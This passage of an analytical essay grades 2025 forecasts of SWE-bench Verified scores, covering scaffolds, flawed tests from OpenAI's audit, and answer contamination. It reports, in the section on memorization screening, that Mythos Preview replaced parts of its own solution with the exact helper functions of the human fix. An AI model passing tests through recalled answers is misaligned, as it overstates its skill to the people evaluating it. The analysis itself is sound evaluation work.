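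The 87% forecast was slightly more accurate than the survey's median of 88%, and much more accurate than the Harvard students' 94.2% from the same month. It also beat the no-change forecast, which was off by 9 points. The error looks a little smaller using the 85% forecast given in the paper's list of contributions. It also looks smaller when the forecast is compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% with parallel attempts, which is arguably the right comparison because the forecast was based on the highest reported scores, with no limit on the number of attempts.

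The best check on the 54% forecast for January 2026 is mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold behind SWE-bench's Bash Only results, which gives the model only the command line as a tool. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, with about 100 lines of Python, had reached 65% using Claude Sonnet 4. That was 11 points above the forecast, with six months to go.

Scores kept rising after that. The scaffold's download page, *Nano SWE Agent*, lists 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. When the SWE-bench team ran the scaffold on a new set of models in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 76.8%, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Opus 4.5 had been available since November, so 76.8% is a fair estimate of what a simple scaffold could do in January. Vals AI, a company that runs its own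 tests, measured 76.4% for the same model and scaffold.

### How comparable are the two simple scaffolds?

The mini-SWE-agent scaffold has an even simpler set of tools than the researchers' scaffold, with no separate tool for editing files. Its developers also say they don't tune it for higher scores. But they ran most of the leading models in February 2026 at a high reasoning setting, whereas the low-elicitation forecast was meant to exclude extra computation when a model is used.

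The larger problem is that scores in the researchers' scaffold were unusually low from the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.1% of the tasks in it and 49.0% in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scaffold was also simple, with a command line and an editing tool, but the details of how such tools work can matter a lot. Anthropic tried several designs for the editing tool and chose one where the model gives an exact piece of text and its replacement. If the text doesn't occur exactly once in the file, the model gets an error message and can try again.

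To correct for the low starting point, we can add the difference between 33.1% and 49.0%, which is 0.66 in log-odds, to the 54% forecast. This raises the forecast to about 70%, which is still too low, but by 4 to 7 points instead of 20 or more. The correction is probably an upper limit, since nobody has shown that mini-SWE-agent would have matched Anthropic's scaffold on the older model.

Progress within mini-SWE-agent supports the same conclusion. The score rose from 65% with Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to 76.8% with Opus 4.5, released six months later, a gain of about 0.09 in log-odds per month. The researchers' forecasts of 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028 imply almost the same pace, 0.085 per month. The comparison is rough because the scaffold changed between the two runs and Sonnet 4 wasn't the strongest model available in May. The SWE-bench team's GPT-5 results (2025)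 show Claude Opus 4 ahead of it. Still, the method's forecasts seem to have been roughly right about the pace of progress in 2025 but wrong about the level that simple scaffolds started from.

A simple set of tools can also take a lot of effort to arrive at. In July 2025, the same month that mini-SWE-agent scored 65%, Alex Netsch (2025) of the software company Bloop reported 71.1% in *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, using little more than a command line and an editing tool. Bloop chose this setup after many failed experiments, having found that removing custom tools worked best. The result is better evidence of how few tools a good model needs than of what it can do without elicitation.

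### The dates for 90%

The researchers estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. They resampled their data at random, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all, then refitted the curves and noted when the forecast reached 90%. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates for high elicitation ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The actual date is well inside that range. Bootstrapping only covers uncertainty from the choice of data, not the possibility that a line and a sigmoid are the wrong shapes.

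The forecast was only about a month early, which is impressive for one made more than a year ahead, but it was partly lucky. Its smooth curve put scores at 87% in January and slightly above 90% by early April. The top score stayed at 80.9% until 6 April, when the curve was about ten points too high, and Mythos Preview then jumped past the curve overnight. If Anthropic had announced that model in the summer instead, the forecast would have been several months too optimistic, like most of the others from early 2025.

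The predicted date for simple scaffolds, January 2028, was far too late. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0% in Vals AI's run of mini-SWE-agent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language-model progress, lists a score for Fable 5 under July. Either month is about a year and a half before the predicted date.

By the start of September 2026, Vals AI had recorded scores of at least 90% for ten models in the same scaffold. One of them, GLM 5.3 Flash, cost about two cents per task. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, one percentage point above the score Anthropic had reported for it.

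A poor starting scaffold can't explain all of the error. If we raise the forecast by the same 0.66 in log-odds, the expected date for 90% moves from January 2028 to about May 2027, which is still almost a year late. The rest comes from the acceleration in 2026. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, the mini-SWE-agent score rose by about 0.27 in log-odds per month, three times the pace of 2025.

### Why did elaborate scaffolds lose their advantage?

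The forecasts for January 2026 implied a gap of 33 points between the best reported score and the score with a simple scaffold. The gap was 28 points at the end of 2024, when the best public agents scored 62.2% and o1 scored 34.2% in the researchers' scaffold. By early 2026, it was about four points for Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% in Anthropic's tests and 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent.

The gap between the best scores and those in a simple scaffold was bound to narrow somewhat as scores approached 100%, but it narrowed more than that effect explains. If the gap in log-odds had stayed the same as in late 2024, a best score of 80.9% would have corresponded to about 57% in a simple scaffold.

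The most likely reason is that developers trained the models to do what scaffolds had done for them. Early chat models needed a lot of help to search a repository, keep to a plan and recover from errors. During 2025, companies trained their models specifically for long coding tasks with a command line. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) points out that Anthropic dropped its earlier custom scaffold when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The researchers fitted one curve to simple scaffolds and another to elaborate ones, which assumes that the advantage of a good scaffold persists. They had no data showing that training would give the models the same abilities.

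Results from early 2026 support this explanation, though not for every model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page of published results, lists scores for the same models in three scaffolds. SWE-agent is the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
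| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |

The scaffold made almost no difference to Opus 4.5 or Qwen3-Coder-Next, but Sonnet 4.5 still gained more than seven points from SWE-agent.

Vals AI found cases where the simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scored higher than a commercial one. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But the commercial agents also did less work. Claude Code cost $0.67 per task and took just over two minutes, while mini-SWE-agent cost $1.92 and took more than nine. Companies design these products to be fast and affordable as well as accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that a minimal scaffold is better for the same money.

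### Was the method too conservative?

The researchers warned that their forecasts did not account for recent progress in using more computation when a model answers. Reasoning models such as o1 rely on this, but almost all the models in the data predated them. Apollo Research reports that some of the researchers therefore considered the estimates too conservative, possibly even the high-elicitation ones.

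The researchers were right about the simple scaffold, and extra computation is probably part of the reason. On SWE-rebench, a benchmark with similar tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many tasks with high reasoning effort as in its standard setting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The effect of extra computation is hard to separate from that of training on coding tasks, because companies introduced both at about the same time. The researchers' warning also mentioned such training.

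The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench in January 2026 was six points too high, so the warning was wrong in that case. One possible explanation is that the best scores of late 2024 already included some of the gains from extra computation. One of the agents in that data was built on o1, and the top leaderboard entries could use as many steps and attempts as their developers would pay for. Some of the later progress would then have come from models achieving on their own what expensive agents had already achieved, which raised the simple-scaffold scores much more than the top score.

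The forecasts for other benchmarks were too low, so SWE-bench with high elicitation was an exception, much as SWE-bench was in the AI 2025 survey. The researchers predicted 66% on Cybench for January 2026 with high elicitation, and the result was 82%. On RE-Bench they predicted 0.73 with a simple scaffold, and the actual best was 1.13. They expected AI to match the expert level of 1.0 around December 2026, but it had done so about a year earlier. Their 95% interval for that date was wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, because the data constrained the estimate only weakly.

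### Other extrapolations

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, used an even simpler method. It fitted a sigmoid directly to the best scores over time, with no Elo ratings in between, and concluded that benchmarks like SWE-bench were "on track to be solved in 2026". Pimpale and colleagues had tested this method, among others. Epoch AI included scores that companies had obtained with private methods, but expected a similar trend from the public leaderboard alone. It made no allowance for faulty tasks either, reasoning that most scores were still too far below any ceiling those tasks might impose to affect the fit much.

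The forecast was right. The top score passed 95% in June 2026, and by September Vals AI had stopped testing new models on SWE-bench Verified because scores had saturated. Epoch AI didn't define "solved" or attach a probability to the forecast, so we can't score it as precisely as a forecast of a date or a percentage.

A rough version of the calculation shows why the trend pointed to 2026. The top single-attempt score rose from 49.0% in October 2024 to 74.9% in August 2025, a gain of 0.12 in log-odds per month. At that rate, scores would have reached 90% in May 2026 and 95% in late November. They actually reached 90% about a month earlier than that and 95% more than five months earlier. The longer trend was still a better guide than the slow progress of late 2025, which had made Manifold traders doubt that scores would reach 95% in 2026.

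Extrapolating from a short trend can also produce large errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own tasks, the time horizons of models from 2024 doubled every 143 days. Over a year, the faster rate multiplies the time horizon by 37 and the slower one by about 6.

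The faster rate can't have lasted through 2025. In Vals AI's simple scaffold, Opus 4.5 solved 75% of the tasks that reviewers had rated at 15 minutes to an hour and 40% of those rated at one to four hours, so its time horizon on these tasks was probably an hour or two. At the faster rate, horizons grow 37-fold in a year, so the horizon a year earlier would have been two or three minutes. That is implausible, because the best public agents of December 2024 already solved 62.2% of a benchmark where most tasks are rated at more than 15 minutes.

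METR did not use this trend to forecast scores, and it gave a good reason to distrust the 70-day figure. The reviewers' time estimates for the easiest tasks were shorter than the times METR's own contractors took. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so their time horizons came out too short, and the later growth looked faster than it was.

A personal web page, *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, gives a projection of 82.3% against the actual 80.9% and calls this "98.3% accuracy". The page presents the projection together with the result, as a check on its method, so the 1.4-point error is less impressive than it would be for a forecast made a year ahead. The accuracy figure is 80.9 divided by 82.3, a very lenient measure. By the same measure, the forecast of 87% was 93% accurate, and an assumption in October 2025 that the top score would stay at 77.2% would have been 95% accurate.

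## Did flawed tests and leaked answers distort the scores?

Flawed tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, while leaked answers raised them. The flawed tests made the last tasks harder than forecasters assumed in 2025, but they did not create a fixed ceiling near 81%. Remembered solutions probably contributed to the gains of 2026, though they probably account for less than half of the jump to 93.9%.

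### What did OpenAI's audit find?

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass, even for a skilled person.

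In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail the issue didn't mention. One such task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include in its diagrams the type labels that programmers write in their code. The human developers put part of the work in a new function called get_annotation. The tests load that function by name and crash if it doesn't exist, so a patch can add the feature correctly and still fail.

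Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for behaviour the issue didn't ask for. In one sympy task, the issue reports that a function for solving xⁿ = a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed this in the same pull request as two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the requested issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

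The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to tasks that o3, a strong model, did not solve consistently. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Some of the other 362 may also have faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so those faults rarely block a correct patch. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI has not published its verdicts for each task, so outsiders can't check them or rescore models without the flawed tasks.

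### Models broke through the implied ceiling

If no system could pass a flawed task, the highest possible score would be:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 418 / 500 = 83.6%

Scores stalled at around 81% before April 2026, which was consistent with this limit. Mythos Preview then solved an average of 469.5 tasks per trial. Since only 418 tasks were sound, it must have passed an average of at least 51 flawed ones.

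The table shows the same calculation for other models, using scores Anthropic reported for its own models and three results Vals AI obtained with mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Tested by | Score | Failed tasks | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | 95.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51 |
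| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Vals AI | 96.2% | 19 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Vals AI | 96.4% | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Vals AI | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |

The last three models come from three different companies, so the ability to pass most of the flawed tasks isn't limited to Anthropic's models. It also predates Mythos Preview. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

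### Why did Epoch AI count fewer faulty tasks?

Epoch AI's lower figure comes from Brand and Denain, who estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14, or 35%, to be invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Extending that rate to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

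The two teams mainly disagree about what counts as a fault. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, that would be about 48 tasks, which is within Brand and Denain's range. But Brand and Denain were deliberately strict because they wanted an upper bound. In one task they counted as invalid, the issue mentions a problem with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. A careful programmer might well handle both without being asked. Brand and Denain thought a looser standard would put the rate closer to 5%.

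Opus 5 failed only 3% of the tasks in Vals AI's later run, which suggests that very few are impossible to pass. OpenAI's engineers could still be right that other tasks have unfair tests, because a model can pass an unfair test by remembering or guessing the hidden requirement.

Models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks in Epoch AI's own runs, but this figure probably understates what they could do. It predates Epoch AI's upgrade of its test setup on 12 February 2026. In the earlier setup, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which counted as failing the task. The new setup includes editing tools in the formats that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and its token limits are high enough that models rarely reach them.

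Epoch AI doesn't say how much the upgrade raised scores, so we can't tell how many tasks had gone unsolved because of the test setup. The upgrade doesn't affect the official result for 2025, because the 80.9% came from Anthropic's own test.

### How could the answers leak?

The benchmark's issues and fixes are public, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so they could easily be in any recent model's training data.

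To test what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to try different prompts, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI reports that each of the three tested models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

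The published examples vary in strength. Gemini's is the most convincing because Gemini got only a task's identifier and returned details of the issue and the corrected lines of code. GPT-5.2 got a hint that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. That hint gives away most of the fix, but GPT-5.2 also produced the check for a missing password that the real fix contains. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that the fix deleted. This is weaker evidence because the comment was in the old code, which any agent working on the task can read.

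OpenAI did not report how many tasks showed strong contamination, or how often memorization turned a failure into a pass. It gave one example where memorization probably helped. A Django task requires a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A person who knows the current version of Django might also remember that, but an engineer fixing a new bug has no release notes describing the fix.

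Answers can also leak through the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues that found the issue or its comments contained the solution for about a third of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. These hints make the benchmark easier, but they were there from the start, so they can't explain why scores rose slowly in 2025 and quickly in 2026.

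An agent might find the fix in the repository's history, which can include changes made after the issue was reported. Epoch AI deletes this later history and blocks network access to prevent that.

### Did contamination produce the long-term rise?

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how much contamination had raised the scores of 123 leaderboard submissions. To check whether each model had trained on a project's code, they found snippets that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere, gave the model the beginning of each, and counted how often it continued them correctly. Every closed model they analyzed showed signs of having trained on the projects. They then counted a task as contaminated if the human fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended, because the model had probably seen it.

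They validated the method on three open models with known training data. Given one contaminated task and one clean one, the method would rate the contaminated task as more suspicious about nine times out of ten.

Removing the contaminated tasks lowered the overall scores of the top ten submissions by up to 11.8% in relative terms. With the largest drop, a score of 75% would fall to about 66%. On tasks rated as taking one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. But these tasks make up only about 8% of the benchmark, so this result depends on a few dozen tasks at most.

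The effect was much smaller for newer models, falling from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025. If these estimates are right, scores on clean tasks rose faster between 2023 and 2025 than the headline scores did. This contradicts OpenAI's claim that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training, at least up to October 2025, when the data end.

Wu and colleagues may have overestimated the effect of contamination, because the tasks left after filtering could be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Most of the fixes are older than the models' training data, so the remaining tasks are largely ones where developers later removed or rewrote the fix.

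### Did Mythos Preview remember the solutions?

Anthropic screened Mythos Preview's patches for memorization before publishing its scores. A Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorized. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for long comments copied from the fix.

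Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older models it was comparing, and flagged a task if any attempt looked suspicious. It then rescored the models without the flagged tasks. This was cautious, because Mythos Preview could lose credit for a task it had solved without memorization if an older model might have memorized it.

Anthropic repeated the calculation with stricter and looser thresholds for what counts as memorized. At a probability threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead would still be more than nine points.

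Anthropic found some evidence of memorization. As it put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. We would expect this if Mythos Preview had memorized solutions to some harder tasks that the others couldn't solve. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote and tested its own solution, then replaced parts of it with the exact helper functions from the human fix.

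The screening is good evidence that Mythos Preview did not get most of its lead by copying whole solutions. It is weaker evidence about the flawed tasks, because a model that remembers only the name get_annotation could write the rest of the patch itself, and the result might look original. Anthropic also did the screening itself, and in June it referred readers to the same results instead of publishing new ones for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

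### How did it pass at least 51 flawed tasks?

A model can pass many of the tests that are too wide without remembering the answer. A strong model that tries sympy's equation solver on a range of inputs may find and fix the other two faults. It may likewise find and fix the negative minutes in Brand and Denain's example. Models have become more thorough, and their extra work helps them pass a wide test when it happens to match what the developers did.

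That can't be the whole explanation. Only 33 of the 82 flawed tasks had wide tests or miscellaneous faults. Even if Mythos Preview passed all 33, it must also have passed at least 18 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests. By the same reasoning, Opus 5 passed at least 34 of the 49 in Vals AI's run.

Some narrow tests may be less of an obstacle than they seem. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July, its reviewers distinguished missing requirements from ambiguities that a programmer can resolve by studying the surrounding code. OpenAI did not describe making this distinction in February, so some of the 82 tasks may have had only ambiguities of this kind. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so the audited tasks could also include some that o3 had solved in many of its 64 runs.

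Some tests require an exact function name. A model might guess get_annotation, which is a fairly natural name, but it is unlikely to guess correctly on dozens of tasks. Memorization is the more plausible explanation for passes on many of these narrow tests, especially since OpenAI found models reproducing fixes from the same benchmark. Without OpenAI's list of flawed tasks, nobody outside the company can say how many passes came from guessing and how many from memorization.

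### Can defects explain the slow 2025 and the jump of 2026?

Flawed tests explain part of the slow progress in 2025. Opus 4.5 failed about 95 tasks. If it passed 31 flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, then 51 of its failures were on flawed tasks and 44 on sound ones. To reach the survey's forecast of 88%, it would have had to pass 35 more tasks, or about four fifths of the sound ones it had failed. The forecast was therefore much harder to reach than it looked, though not impossible.

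The same assumption also suggests that the headline scores may have overstated progress in 2025. At 71.7%, o3 solved about 358 tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved 46 more. If none of the tasks o3 solved were flawed, sound tasks account for only about 15 of that increase. If both models solved equally many flawed tasks, sound tasks account for all of it. Flawed tests help explain why the last tasks were difficult, but they don't show that the models were improving faster than their scores suggested.

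Mythos Preview solved about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 also passed 31 flawed tasks, then between 20 and 51 of those 65 were flawed, and much of the gain would have come from tasks that OpenAI considers poor measures of skill. This doesn't mean that the model had memorized all of those solutions. Anthropic's filter removed at most 3.5 points of the 13-point lead.

Other benchmarks suggest a smaller advance. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on Substack, puts Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality tests. It was about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, though the analysis cautions that memorization may have affected that result. Its score on SWE-bench Verified came roughly eight months earlier than expected from the pace of released models in 2025. The trends aren't strictly comparable, but Verified probably exaggerated how much better the model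 was.

### Should the forecasts get different grades?

The official results should stand, because the questions asked about reported scores, and faulty tasks were part of what forecasters had to consider.

Correcting for leaked answers and correcting for flawed tests would move Opus 4.5's score in opposite directions. Removing the 5.2% that Wu and colleagues attribute to contamination for a 2025 model would lower the score from 80.9% to about 77%, further below the survey's forecast of 88%. Counting only the 418 sound tasks would raise it to about 89% if the model passed 31 of the flawed ones. The forecast would then be off by only about one point, although respondents would presumably have given higher numbers for a cleaner benchmark.

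The choice of ceiling matters too. For a ceiling c below 100%, the log-odds formula becomes:

adjusted log-odds = ln(p / (c − p))

If the highest possible score is 98%, which is compatible with the 97.0% in Vals AI's run, the survey's error grows from 0.55 to 0.62, and the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview grows from 1.30 to 1.58. The grade for the 2025 forecast therefore depends little on how many tasks we think are impossible to pass, but the size of the 2026 jump depends on it more.

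A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had the same difficulty converting scores into time horizons. By the commenter's method, the jump to 93.9% raised the estimated horizon from 6 hours to 34. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling on scores, the results "could really be anything".

Forecasts of when scores would reach 90% or 95% are the hardest to interpret. By OpenAI's count, a model needs to pass at least 32 flawed tasks to reach 90%, and at least 57 to reach 95%. The dates therefore depended partly on when models would start to pass unfair tests, whether through skill, luck or memory. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical model predicted the date for 90% to within about a month without accounting for this. The forecast of the score was accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the method had captured the pace of progress in repairing software,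 because the date depended partly on flawed tasks.

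## Were most forecasts overtaken, and why did they miss?

Most forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were too high for their target dates, although models have since passed every score that the main forecasts named. The errors had several causes. The biggest reason forecasts were too high was probably that many forecasters in early 2025 started from the score of the then-unreleased o3. The timing of a few model releases also had a large effect on which forecasters looked right.

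### Two meanings of "overtaken"

A forecaster underestimated progress if the top score was above the forecast on the target date. Passing the forecast level some months later shows very little, because the top score can't normally fall and will eventually pass almost any level below the ceiling.

The table applies both tests to the main forecasts. A positive error means that the forecast was too high.

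| Forecast | Made | Level | Target date | Error on that date, points | Models reached the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Late 2024 | 90% | Nov 2025 | +9 | 5 months late |
| AI Digest survey | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | 88% | End of 2025 | +7 | 3 months late |
| Metaculus, five people | Dec 2024 | 79.8% | End of 2025 | −1 | 1 month early |
| Metaculus, Harvard students | Feb 2025 | 94.2% | End of 2025 | +13 | 5 months late |
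| Metaculus, date of 75% | Feb 2025 | 75% | Jul 2025 | +2 | 2 months late |
| Metaculus, date of 90% | Feb 2025 | 90% | Sep 2025 | +15 | 6.5 months late |
| Statistical model, best scaffolds | Feb 2025 | 87% | Jan 2026 | +6 | 3 months late |
| Statistical model, date of 90% | Feb 2025 | 90% | Mar 2026 | +9 | 1 month late |
| Statistical model, simple scaffold | Feb 2025 | 54% | Jan 2026 | −20 to −23 | At least 5 months early |
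| AI 2027 | Apr 2025 | 85% | Aug 2025 | +10 | 7 months late |
| Manifold, play money | Oct 2025 | About 83% | End of 2025 | +2 | 3 months late |
| Manifold, date of 95% | Dec 2025 | 95% | Dec 2027 | Not yet due | 18 months early |

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too high on their target dates. Scores beat the other three, including Manifold's forecast date for reaching 95%, which has not arrived yet. If forecasts passed after their target dates also count, scores had overtaken all twelve by 9 June 2026.

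These twelve tests are far from independent. Four of the forecasts are for the top score at the end of 2025. Seven of the levels lie between 80.9% and 93.9%, and Mythos Preview passed them all on 7 April 2026, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

That jump also makes errors in months a poor guide to accuracy. The Manifold traders' 83% was two points too high and the survey's 88% was seven, yet both were three months late because no model had scored between those two figures. The same statistical model was three months late for 87% and one month late for 90%.

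The dates move slightly if only generally available models count. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on 16 April, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. It passed the 85% and 87% levels nine days after Mythos Preview did, but fell just short of the survey's 88%.

### Was progress slower than the survey expected?

Whether progress looks faster or slower than the survey's median forecast depends on the grading date. In log-odds, o3's score of 71.7% is 0.93 and the forecast of 88% is 1.99, so a respondent who started from o3 and answered 88% expected a gain of 1.06 in about twelve months. The table extends that pace past the end of 2025 and compares it with the top single-attempt score.

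| Grading date | Top score | Score at the forecast pace | Actual gain in log-odds | Gain at the forecast pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 80.9% | 88.0% | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| 6 April 2026 | 80.9% | 90.6% | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 7 April 2026 | 93.9% | 90.6% | 1.80 | 1.34 |
| 24 July 2026 | 96.0% | 92.9% | 2.25 | 1.64 |

At the end of 2025, scores had risen about half as fast as forecast. But by 7 April 2026 they had gained 1.80 in under sixteen months, on average about a third faster than forecast.

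The survey asked about the end of 2025, so its forecast of 88% was still off by seven points. Later scores help show whether respondents had a reasonable idea of how fast scores would rise over a year or two. By that standard, the forecast looks much better than it did in January 2026, though nobody in the survey forecast the pace beyond December 2025.

The verdict would change again in late February 2027 if 96.0% were still the highest score any developer had reported, because the forecast pace would then catch up with it. That would be weak evidence of a slowdown in AI progress, since few tasks are left to solve and companies are losing interest in the benchmark.

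### Did o3 make the starting point too high?

A starting score that is too high makes the forecast too high, even if the forecaster is right about the pace. To estimate the size of this effect, we can keep the expected gain of 1.06 and change the starting score. Starting from the 69.1% that o3 scored on release gives a forecast of 86.6%, only slightly more accurate than 88%. Starting from 62.2%, the score of the best public agent in December 2024, gives 82.6%, which is less than two points too high.

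There is a good case for using the lower starting score. In its May 2025 update, AI Digest gave 62% as the best score in December 2024 that met the survey's rules, and 70% as the best since then. It left out o3's announced score, which it understood to be the best of five attempts. On this view, eligible systems took several months of 2025 to approach the score announced for o3.

The survey's other benchmarks fit this explanation. OpenAI's o3 announcement greatly raised the top score on two of the survey's five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Forecasts made after the announcement were about ten points too high on FrontierMath, and the survey's median was too high on SWE-bench. On Cybench and OSWorld, forecasters had no published o3 score to start from, and the median forecasts were too low.

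The starting score on FrontierMath was probably inflated as well. OpenAI measured about 25% for o3 in its own tests, but o3's best result in Epoch AI's tests, which also determined the final result, was closer to 18.7%. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had made a similar mistake, expecting in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. They reached 40.7%, and the analyst attributed part of the error to reading too much into o3.

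However, some forecasts that did not depend on o3 were also too high. Amodei made his guess before OpenAI announced o3, and the statistical model used scores from public leaderboards. The o3 score can explain much of the survey's error, but something else must have held scores back in 2025 or made forecasters too optimistic.

### Was it the S-curve?

Some survey respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. AI Digest summarized the group's view as SWE-bench Verified "likely saturating by the end of 2025".

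The argument worked well for other benchmarks. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the top score rose from 35% to 82% on Cybench and from 24.5% to 72.6% on OSWorld, a gain of about 2.1 in log-odds on each. The OSWorld figure is rough because its tasks changed. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was 1.24 measured from the survey's original starting score of 55%, or 0.51 measured from o3's score.

Log-odds already account for the flattening of a standard S-curve, so SWE-bench scores rose slowly even after that correction. The argument's weakness was that respondents could use it to estimate roughly where scores would stop, but not when. Someone who expects a benchmark to saturate at about 90% may forecast close to 90% without working out whether twelve months is long enough to reach it.

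Not knowing a benchmark's maximum score does not always matter. On RE-Bench, the maximums listed in the survey's notes for the seven tasks average 1.82. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* used 1.67, and AI Digest thought the true maximum might be around 2.0. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, apparently without considering any limit. But the uncertainty did not hurt the median forecast of 1.1, which was almost exactly right, because the result of 1.13 was far below all three maximums.

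On SWE-bench Verified, uncertainty about the ceiling mattered most at the end of 2025, when scores had stalled near 81%. Someone who agreed with the commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that scores would saturate well below 100% would have forecast a late date for 95%, or none at all. That belief could help explain why the Manifold traders' date was 18 months too late. It cannot explain why some forecasts for 2025 were too high, since it should have lowered them.

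### Did forecasters misjudge reasoning models and scaffolds?

Reasoning models arrived shortly before most of these forecasts, so a forecaster who ignored them would be expected to underestimate progress. The statistical model was fitted mostly to older kinds of models, and it usually underestimated progress, except in its SWE-bench forecast for the best scaffolds.

The survey respondents, by contrast, overestimated progress. Many expected large gains from reasoning models, and the SWE-bench forecasts based on that expectation were too high. Epoch AI found the same argument among people who forecast 1.2 or more on RE-Bench, which was also too high. Respondents may have counted some of the gain twice, since o3's 71.7% already included much of what reasoning could add on these tasks.

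Elicitation had a similar effect. At the end of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the statistical researchers' simple scaffold, while the best public agent using the same model scored 62.2%. That difference is 1.2 in log-odds, more than respondents who started from o3's score expected from a year of progress.

Part of the models' improvement did not raise the top score because it replaced work that scaffolds had already been doing. In Anthropic's own tests, the score rose from 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80.9% for Opus 4.5, a gain of 1.48 in log-odds over 13 months. The gain from the best public agent of December 2024 to 80.9% was only 0.95 over 11 months. Anthropic may have changed its test setup between the two models, so some of the first gain may not come from the model.

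This may explain why the best scores rose less in 2025 than forecasters expected. They could see the best agents' scores but had little way of knowing how much of those scores the next models would merely reproduce.

### How much depended on release dates?

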